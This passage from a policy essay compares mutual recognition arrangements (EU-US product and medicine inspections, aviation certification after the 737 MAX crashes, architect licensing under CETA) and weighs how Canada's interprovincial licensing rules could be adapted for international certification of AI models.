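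Business leaders and senior politicians on both sides had put a lot of effort into the agreement, but by 2016 only two of its six sectors, telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, were working. Correia de Brito and colleagues estimate that these two covered about a fifth of the trade the agreement was supposed to help. The sectors for medicines, medical devices and electrical goods didn't work, and the one for recreational boats had been inactive since 2006.

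Telecommunications had some advantages for mutual recognition. Makers of phones and radios want their products to work together, so they rely heavily on international standards. A laboratory can check a radio's signal against a published limit with little room for interpretation. Delays are also expensive in an industry whose parts cross several borders.

Other American regulators were less willing to rely on European bodies. In electrical safety, the workplace safety agency insisted on approving laboratories itself rather than simply accepting those that European governments had designated. The agreement gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) three years to decide whether each European country's system was equivalent to its own, which wasn't enough time. The transition for medical devices should already have ended when the FDA and its partners issued their fourth progress report on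 it, covering the year to December 2002.

The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a coalition of American and European consumer groups, opposed mutual recognition for medical devices in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) because it would shift regulators' duties to private bodies in another country. It also argued that binding two systems together would make either one harder to improve. This worry is reasonable, since a regulator that wanted to raise its standard would have to consider whether the agreement still worked, but most of the 1998 agreement had too little effect to test it.

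The wider evidence on such agreements is better but thin. Correia de Brito and colleagues discuss nine studies based on interviews, surveys and cases, six of which found a clear gain in trade. The other three found little or no effect, partly because governments hadn't put the agreements into practice. Governments rarely publish figures on how their agreements are used, so it's hard to know how many others go largely unused.

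### Medicine inspections, two decades later

Recognition eventually worked for medicines because the US and the EU changed how they established trust. A 2012 US law let the FDA rely on inspections by foreign authorities that it judged capable of meeting American requirements. European countries already audited each other's medicine inspectorates, and FDA staff began observing these audits in 2014. A new version of the medicine annex took effect on 1 November 2017.

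The FDA assessed every EU country's authority separately. It had recognised eight when the new annex took effect, and it finished with Slovakia in July 2019, when the EU had 28 members. The process took about five years from the first observed audits and ended more than twenty years after the original agreement.

Suppose a factory near Cork makes tablets for the EU and the US. The FDA can use the Irish inspectors' report instead of sending its own inspectors. It still decides whether the medicine can be sold in the US, and it can inspect the factory itself if the report raises concerns. The EU-US annex that allows this at first left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. The two sides extended it to veterinary medicines in 2023.

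The arrangement meant that the FDA could still use European reports when it postponed most foreign inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. It also avoids much of what the consumer groups objected to, because the inspectors work for public authorities and each side still makes its own decision on the product.

Inspecting a factory is somewhat like auditing an AI developer's safety procedures, since both examine how an organisation works over time. But both sides already had similar rules on clean rooms, records and quality checks, and their inspectors had decades of experience. The FDA's step-by-step approach would probably take longer for AI, because few authorities have any experience with AI inspections.

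### Aircraft after the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had relied on each other for decades before a failure showed the danger of doing so. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries generally accept each other's certificates for individual aircraft if the issuing country meets international minimum standards. For new designs, the regulator in the manufacturer's country does the full assessment, and other countries check selected parts of it before issuing their own approval. The EU and the US set out how they do this in an aviation safety agreement that took effect in 2011.

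The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examined the Boeing 737 MAX, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relied on much of that work when it approved the aircraft soon afterwards, in 2017. The FAA likewise relies on EASA for Airbus aircraft. The host issues its own certificate, much as Ontario does for our electrician, but it can examine a foreign design in more depth than Ontario can examine her training.

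Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing hadn't described the software in the pilots' manuals. The FAA had delegated a large part of the certification work to Boeing employees, and a panel of regulators from several countries later found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function.

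EASA had therefore relied on the FAA, which had in turn relied on Boeing. A host regulator needs to know how much of the home regulator's finding comes from the manufacturer, and the certificate alone wouldn't have shown EASA this. The same would apply to an AI certificate that depended largely on the developer's own test results.

On 12 March 2019 EASA grounded the MAX in Europe, a day before the FAA did so in the US. It then insisted on reviewing the design changes itself, flew its own tests, and extended its review beyond MCAS to other parts of the flight controls. The FAA let the aircraft fly again on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021.

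The regulators also imposed slightly different conditions. EASA allowed crews to stop a false stall warning by disconnecting it, and for a time it barred the aircraft from some approaches that require very precise navigation. EASA also said it would examine more safety-critical systems itself in future American designs. Manufacturers now have to satisfy two regulators on more points, which takes more time, but after 346 deaths it's hard to call the extra checks wasteful.

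The aviation agreement survived the crisis, and in 2026 EASA and the FAA still approve new designs under it. EASA still leaves most of the work on American aircraft to the FAA. It could reduce its reliance on the FAA because it employed engineers who understood the aircraft. A small country that had approved the MAX based on the FAA's judgment had little choice but to wait for others to reach conclusions.

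Politics can also upset these arrangements. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to withdraw American certification from aircraft built in Canada because Canada hadn't yet approved several Gulfstream business jets, not because of doubts about Canadian engineering. Regulators need the power to withdraw certification in an emergency, but governments can easily use it as leverage in a trade dispute.

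### An architect in Halifax, Toronto and Paris

Recognition of architects between Canada and the EU is the most direct comparison with Canada's own system, because the same architect can use both. The EU–Canada trade agreement, CETA, has applied provisionally since 2017. It lets professional bodies propose recognition agreements for their own occupations, but doesn't require anyone to recognise qualifications. Canadian and European architects' organisations negotiated the first such agreement. A joint EU–Canada committee adopted it in October 2024, and it is in force in 2026.

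An architect can use the recognition agreement after at least twelve years of combined education, training and practice, including at least four years of practice after getting a licence. She can then apply to the other jurisdiction's regulator for a licence without going through its full ordinary process for foreign applicants.

Suppose a Halifax architect studied for five years, trained in an office for three and got her Nova Scotia licence a year ago. If she moves to Toronto, she's entitled to an Ontario licence on application, because the Canadian Free Trade Agreement requires no minimum experience. To work in Paris under the EU agreement, she needs twelve years of study, training and practice, including four as a licensed architect. She has nine years in total and one with a licence, so she'll meet both requirements in three years.

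The experience requirement makes some sense. Regulators on each side know less about the other's schools than Ontario's regulators know about Nova Scotia's, and years of practice without trouble are evidence of competence that doesn't depend on comparing courses. But experience is a crude measure of skill, so the rule excludes a brilliant young architect while accepting a mediocre one with a long career.

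An architect moving from the EU to Canada can combine the two systems. If a French architect gets an Ontario licence under the EU agreement and later moves to Manitoba, Manitoba should have to accept the Ontario licence, just as Saskatchewan has to accept the Manitoba licence of a nurse who trained in Manila. The EU agreement may therefore bind provinces that had little contact with French architects, because one province's decision carries over to the rest.

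Architects can move much more freely within the EU than under the agreement with Canada, but member states harmonised part of the training first. For a qualification to be recognised automatically in other member states, EU law requires at least five years of full-time study, or four years of study and two years of supervised practice.

Under CETA, each profession has to negotiate its own agreement, much as in Canada before 2009. The first agreement took seven years. At that pace, most professions will have no agreement for a long time. A reluctant professional body can also prevent one by not proposing it.

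### Conditions that recur

In nearly all of these cases, governments recognised each other's certification where their rules were already close. Besides the 1998 agreement, the EU and the US have one on marine equipment, from 2004. Correia de Brito and colleagues explain that it rests on International Maritime Organization rules, which are essentially the same everywhere, so each side's inspectors can check a life jacket against the same requirements. They also cite research in which harmonising standards increased trade more than mutual recognition did.

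Australia and New Zealand show that countries can recognise each other's goods and licences without having identical rules. Most goods that can legally be sold in one country can be sold in the other, and a plumber licensed in Auckland is entitled to a licence in Sydney. This is about as close as two countries have come to the Canadian system. But the two have similar laws, a long history of open borders for workers, and ministers who meet regularly to deal with problems. Their arrangement also leaves out doctors, and each country keeps its own rules for medicines.

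Rules that are similar at first can diverge later. Swiss makers of medical devices used to sell in the EU under the EU–Swiss mutual recognition agreement. When new EU rules on devices took effect in May 2021, the two sides hadn't updated that part of the agreement, so Swiss companies had to meet the same obligations as companies from any other non-EU country. The new EU–Swiss package may restore recognition, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026). An AI agreement that depended on matching rules would face such changes far more often.

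Regulators have also wanted to see each other at work. Common Criteria members watch a newcomer evaluate real products, and the FDA observed European audits before relying on them. The architects' agreement relies on years of practice instead of observation. Japan has tried a simpler approach, naming foreign testing bodies itself and accepting their results without a treaty, but it had recognised only seven this way. A government can do this quickly with laboratories it knows, but its own exporters get nothing in return.

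Limited scope also seems to have helped. The medicine agreement covers factory inspections, and Common Criteria binds members above level 2 only where they share a profile. The 1998 agreement covered six sectors with very different regulators, and its ambitious parts stalled while the modest ones worked. The drawback is that limited agreements often leave out or only partly cover the products that worry regulators most, such as vaccines or highly secure chips.

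Finally, hosts have kept the power to stop relying on a partner. The table of contents of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 21* lists separate sections, within the American rules on medicines and devices, on preserving each regulator's authority and on suspending recognition. EASA grounded the MAX within two days of the second crash, before investigators had established the cause. A Canadian province that posts an exception has to show that workers lack a skill the job needs. That burden is reasonable for deciding whether an accountant from another province can audit a company's books. Aircraft regulators haven't accepted it, because another plane could crash while they waited for that kind of proof.

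## Could the Canadian rules be adapted to AI certificates when national standards differ?

Most of the Canadian rules could work for AI certificates with some changes, but automatic acceptance, the central rule, would be the hardest to adopt. This is because accepting a badly tested AI model might give a dangerous tool to anyone with an internet connection, while accepting a badly trained electrician puts some buildings at risk. Countries that trust each other's testers could still accept certificates for some hazards and publish the extra tests they require for others.

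| Canadian rule | AI counterpart | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Common exam for a trade | Common tests for a hazard | With changes |
| Automatic acceptance of licences | Host approves any model the home country has certified | Not yet for the most dangerous capabilities |
| Closed list of demands | Fixed list of what a host may ask a developer for | Yes, with a longer list |
| Published exceptions that the host must justify | Published extra tests, with reasons | Yes, with a lower standard of proof at first |
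| Refusing or restricting one worker | Refusing or restricting one model | Yes |
| 30 days to decide | The same, plus urgent warnings between regulators | With changes |
| Dispute panels and fines | International panels | Panels with changes, fines probably not |

### What would carry over

Countries could create something like the Red Seal exam by giving every model the same questions and marking the answers in the same way. They would need to guard the questions more closely than the Red Seal Program does, because a developer could train a model on leaked questions, which would affect every copy of that model. Testers would also have to write new questions every few months as models gained new abilities.

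ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, is the nearest thing to a common standard today. AWS, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates under it for parts of their business, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. But a management certificate is more like proof that an electrical contractor keeps good records than proof that the contractor has passed a wiring exam.

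Governments have at least promised to work on common tests. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries, including Canada, the UK, France and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) with nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. For comparison, the provinces took six or seven years after their first apprenticeship conference to produce their first common standards.

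Automatic acceptance is harder. The UK AI Security Institute has written that the science is too new for independent evaluations to act as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. If testers can't give that assurance at home, a foreign government has little reason to accept their certificates. Automatic acceptance might work sooner for narrow products such as face recognition, because a tester can compare the system's answers with people's known identities.

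Automatic acceptance also wouldn't help most American developers, because the US doesn't certify their models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US is keeping a self-regulatory approach. In September, six companies signed a White House plan based on independent audits and internal controls.

The closed list of demands would be easier to copy. A host country could ask for the certificate, the home country's test report, the exact version and settings tested, proof of insurance and a record of serious incidents. Canadian regulators can ask for proof of good standing from every province where a worker currently holds a licence, so an AI regulator might ask about every country that has certified the model.

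Developers would benefit from such a list too. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that some countries might use an international monitoring body to learn about the capabilities of leading companies in rival states. A closed list could stop a host from demanding a developer's source code or a copy of the model as a condition of entry.

A host country could also publish its extra tests, much as provinces publish exceptions, with the reasons and the expected duration. Developers could then read every country's extra requirements before launching a model. But a province must show an actual deficiency if its exception is challenged, and proof of a new danger from AI may come too late. An AI agreement could let a host country act on reasonable suspicion for, say, 90 days and then require it to provide evidence.

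Under Article 708 of the Canadian Free Trade Agreement, the labour ministers' forum must list all exceptions in an annual report and assess whether the labour mobility rules have had unintended harmful effects. It must also review the whole chapter every five years. An annual report would suit AI well, but a five-year review would come far too late.

The rules on individual workers carry over surprisingly well:

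- A Canadian regulator can refuse a worker because of her disciplinary record. An AI regulator could refuse a model that had caused serious incidents, or one whose developer had hidden test results.
- A worker who hasn't practised for years may have to retrain, and a model whose certificate is too old could likewise need new tests.
- If the home country certified a model only for conversation, without access to tools, the host could apply the same restriction.
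- A province can require a language test if the worker hasn't already passed an equivalent one. Similarly, a Japanese regulator could check a model's safeguards in Japanese if the home country had tested them only in English.

Thirty days should be enough for a host to check documents. The deadline for the home regulator to tell everyone else that it has withdrawn a certificate matters more, and for a model that millions of people use, it should probably be a matter of hours. The Paris Declaration supports rapid alert systems but sets no time limit.

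Canadian dispute panels are too slow for AI. A developer would have replaced its model several times before a panel ruled and the loser complied. A standing panel of technical experts might decide a narrow question, such as whether a flaw is real, within a few weeks. Fines would be harder to arrange between countries than between provinces, where the winner can enforce a penalty in court. Countries could use the Canadian alternative, a bank guarantee that pays on demand, but probably few governments would agree to provide one for AI certificates.

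### One model, two standards

Suppose countries A and B from the earlier example adopt the Canadian rules for AI certificates. Both test whether chatbots will help with hacking, fraud and chemical weapons, and their rules differ only on chemical weapons. A requires a model to refuse at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests about these weapons, and B requires 99. A model refuses 97, so A certifies it, and its developer applies to sell it in B.

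B can't reject the model just because it would have failed B's own test. B has to show an actual material deficiency, so it needs to examine the three requests the model answered.

If B's chemists find only what a school textbook would contain, the model has no deficiency that matters, and B must accept it. But if one answer gives a workable method for making a nerve agent, B has evidence of such a deficiency, even if the model refused 99 other requests and passed B's own test. The Canadian rule would therefore push both countries to assess how dangerous the answers are as well as count refusals. B would have to do the same for models it certifies itself, or its extra check would look like a disguised trade barrier.

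A might keep the three answers secret for security reasons. B could then ask the model its own questions, since anyone can use a public chatbot. Ontario can't check our electrician's skills without making her sit an exam, so recognition is easier to police for AI in this respect. But B would learn only about the public version's safeguards.

B could then ask the developer to block detailed chemistry questions from users in B, and repeat the chemical weapons test afterwards. It couldn't repeat the hacking and fraud tests, because it has no evidence of a deficiency there. It couldn't ban the model if the block solved the problem. If country C already tested for chemical weapons as strictly as B, models certified in C would be exempt from these demands.

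B would then publish a notice naming country A and describing the difference in the tests, the extra requirement and its expected duration. The notice would have to leave out the dangerous question and answer. If A later raised its standard to match B's, B should withdraw the requirement.

B would have a stronger case for further testing if A had not assessed the intended use at all. Suppose A certified the model only as a chatbot, and the developer wants to sell it in B as an agent that can run programs. A's certificate doesn't cover that use, much as a dental hygienist's licence may not cover injections. B could require a test of how the model behaves when it can run programs and still accept A's findings on everything else.

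The Canadian rules are hard to adapt when B only suspects a problem, because conjecture wasn't enough for Ontario in the accountants case. A temporary right to act on suspicion would give B time to run its own tests.

How much B can insist on also depends on the size of its market. In December 2026 the UK's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). If Britain has this worry, a country of five million people can hardly expect developers to take a special test to sell there. Recognition would at least give it the results of tests done elsewhere.

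### Objections to the comparison

Unlike countries, Canada's provinces share a constitution, a supreme court and a federal government that can put pressure on them. But they ignored panel rulings for years, until the trade agreement included penalties. Australia and New Zealand also recognise each other's licences without a common constitution. Shared institutions matter more for collecting fines, because a province can't easily escape a Canadian court. Countries would have to rely mainly on the threat of closing their markets to each other.

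A worker's skill changes less than a model's behaviour, since a developer can replace a model while keeping its name. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act handles change with an assessment before sale, monitoring after sale and an assessment of "substantial modifications". An international agreement would need a similar rule, and countries would have to agree on which modifications count as substantial.

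Countries could also certify things that change more slowly. *AI Certification: Advancing Ethical Practice by Reducing Information Asymmetries* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp et al., 2021) recommends that certificates emphasise lasting criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and update technical criteria as the technology changes. These certificates would last longer, but a company with well-trained staff can still release a dangerous model. I expect countries would need both a long-term certificate for the developer and a short-term one for each version of the model.

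One bad certificate could cause harm in many countries at once. Suppose testers in one country miss a dangerous flaw one time in five. If equally good testers in a second country check independently, both will miss it about one time in 25 (0.2 × 0.2). A host country that accepts the first country's certificate gives up that second check. The real loss is probably smaller, because testers who use similar methods tend to miss the same things.

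Recognition could also free testers to look for other dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff focused on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. National governments often specialise in risks that match their priorities and expertise. If ten governments stopped repeating each other's fraud tests, some of their staff could look for flaws that nobody has tested for.

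Hosts should also be slower to accept certificates for downloadable models, at least where the hazard is serious. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users may be able to remove its safeguards. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can correct or withdraw it everywhere within hours.

**Developers might choose the most lenient certifier.** A developer can apply to a foreign regulator without moving there, so a small country could collect the fees while users elsewhere bore most of the risk. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that international institutions may need to monitor compliance where countries have incentives to undercut each other's rules. Host countries could also require certificates from the country where the developer has its main business, but that wouldn't help if that country was lenient.

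Even two American proposals would lead to very different certificates. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's proposed evaluator couldn't block a model's release, whereas Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Because a certificate is worth more if the regulator could have refused it, hosts could reasonably accept certificates only from regulators with that power.

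Rival states such as the US and China may not share test data, and are unlikely to show each other how they test AI for weapons knowledge. Their rules also have different aims. Clingendael (2026), a Dutch research institute, notes that China requires AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", which an American regulator would not want to certify.

Ontario can license our electrician without seeing Nova Scotia's exam papers, but it has to trust Nova Scotia's regulator. Rival countries lack that trust, so full recognition between them seems out of reach for now. They might manage something smaller, such as checking whether each has kept a specific promise. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of verification could let the United States and China cooperate on more cross-border risks.

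Military systems would probably stay outside any agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often don't publish the rules that apply instead.

### Proposals for international certification

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries and leaving companies to national regulators. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

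In one version, countries would license three groups:

- developers of models trained with more than about 10^24 computing operations;
- companies that do training above a set scale;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

Countries that couldn't afford their own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. In other countries, national regulators would keep dealing with their own companies, which should reduce the risk of technical secrets leaking to foreign inspectors.

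Under the enforcement rule, a country might have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to get certified. The restrictions would then apply automatically to a country that lost its certificate, and other governments would have to change their laws to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel if an important country left.

The Canadian agreement has no body that certifies provinces. Provinces recognise each other's licences first and use exceptions to deal with any gaps later. Trager and colleagues propose checking a country's regulator before anyone relies on it, as the American Food and Drug Administration did with European medicine inspectors. Checking first seems wiser for AI, because most regulators have little experience with it.

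Chinese aviation law accepts foreign certificates for aircraft and crew if the rules behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum. A similar rule for AI certificates would let countries have different standards as long as they all met a common minimum.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar proposal, modelled on nuclear inspections and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. An international agency would monitor national rules, and countries without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips.

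Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, suggests three layers. The first would be binding rules covering only loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. These rules would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations that also showed capabilities well beyond earlier ones. The second layer would be voluntary technical cooperation, including mutual recognition of conformity assessments. In the third, countries would decide everything else, such as rules on content and how people may use AI.

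Stauffacher takes the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a model. Governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global system and left other banking rules to each country. Stauffacher expects most countries to reject binding rules on AI unless they get access to the technology. This is a fair point because a country without its own AI companies would otherwise accept obligations and get little in return.

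Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments align their test specifications, evidence standards and evaluator qualifications so that they can recognise each other's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". This approach resembles Canada's 1995 procedure. It is safer than automatic acceptance, but reluctant regulators could again spend years comparing standards.

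Other proposals focus on the organisations that do the testing. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that international networks for recognising accredited certifiers and laboratories cover AI, and argues that certified systems would gain easier access to foreign markets. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that scores countries partly on their capacity for recognition and cross-border enforcement, already counts membership of these networks. But although membership shows that a country's accreditation body meets shared standards, it doesn't commit the government to accept any AI certificates.

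Governments have been less specific. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that could set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India didn't sign. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards. CEPA describes the efforts so far as a "cacophony".

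None of these proposals seems to use Canada's licensing rules as a model, although someone may have suggested it elsewhere. They mostly draw on aviation, shipping, finance and nuclear inspections, which already have international bodies. Stauffacher comes closest to the Canadian idea by comparing differences in national AI rules to federalism.

### Three ways to design an agreement

Suppose ten countries each test models for the same six hazards. A developer that wants to sell in all ten would need 60 rounds of testing and ten approvals. An agreement could reduce that work in three ways.

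| Design | Who decides how safe is safe enough? | Rounds of testing, at best | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept test reports only | Each host | 6 | EU–US medicine inspections |
| Accept certificates for a core and publish extra tests | Home country for the core, host for extras | 14 | Canada's rule with exceptions |
| Accept the whole certificate | Home country | 6 | Australia and New Zealand |

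**Accepting only test reports.** The home country would run all six tests, and the other nine would apply their own pass marks to the results. A model that refused 97 of 100 chemical weapons requests could pass in A and fail in B, so the developer would save on testing but still need ten decisions. This is the easiest design to agree on because no country would have to accept another country's view of how much safety is enough.

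The main weakness of accepting the home country's test results is that results from different testers aren't yet comparable enough. A host that doubted the home country's methods would repeat the test and lose the savings. The countries would first need to agree on what a report must contain and what its terms mean. ITU suggests combining the terms from existing standards into one open glossary. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposes that the EU's AI Office and the UK's institute align how they set and measure risk thresholds, so that each can recognise the other's measurements.

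The EU and the US may try something similar for cybersecurity, having committed in August 2025 to negotiating a mutual recognition agreement. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE, in *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), wants the two sides to begin by relying on each other's competent assessors and accepting agreed test results. This would save its members money, but it also fits the history of the 1998 agreement, whose more ambitious parts failed.

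**Countries could accept each other's certificates for a core set of hazards and publish any extra tests.** Suppose the ten countries agree on common tests and pass marks for four hazards. Each accepts the others' certificates for those four and publishes one extra test. The developer would need 14 rounds of testing, four for the core and ten for the extras. Each country would keep some control, and developers would know in advance what each one required.

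Recognising certificates only for an agreed core of hazards is closest to the Canadian system, but it promises less. A province must accept another province's licence in full unless it can justify an exception, while these countries would accept only the parts of a certificate that cover the core. A host country that wanted to add a test for a core hazard could still have to justify it. For other hazards, it would only have to publish the test and apply it equally to domestic models.

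Countries would have to decide which hazards go into the core. Fraud and privacy are probably easier to start with, because testers can share their questions more freely and a mistake is less likely to be catastrophic. Countries have the strongest reason to cooperate on the most serious hazards, but the tests for those are also the most secret. Countries could use Stauffacher's layers to get around this, adopting the same binding rules for the most serious hazards and mutual recognition for the rest.

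I think this is the best long-term aim, although countries could start accepting test reports sooner. The main danger is that host countries would keep adding tests until the shared core made little difference. If each of the ten countries published five extra tests, the developer would need 54 rounds of testing, barely fewer than without an agreement. A joint annual report on extra tests, like the Canadian list of exceptions, would at least show whether this was happening.

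A few countries with similar laws could recognise each other's certificates in full, and a developer would then need six rounds of testing and one approval. The countries would first have to watch each other's testers at work, and they would need the right to suspend recognition quickly. Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a small group and expanding later.

A small group of countries could recognise each other's whole certificates without holding back a larger agreement. Under Article 703 of the Canadian Free Trade Agreement, if two agreements between provinces conflict, the one that is better for labour mobility applies, but only to the provinces that signed it. A similar clause would let three of ten countries recognise whole certificates while the other seven recognised only the core.

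A small group of countries would probably leave out the US and China, where companies develop most frontier models. Its members might agree completely on how to treat each other's certificates but have few frontier models to certify.
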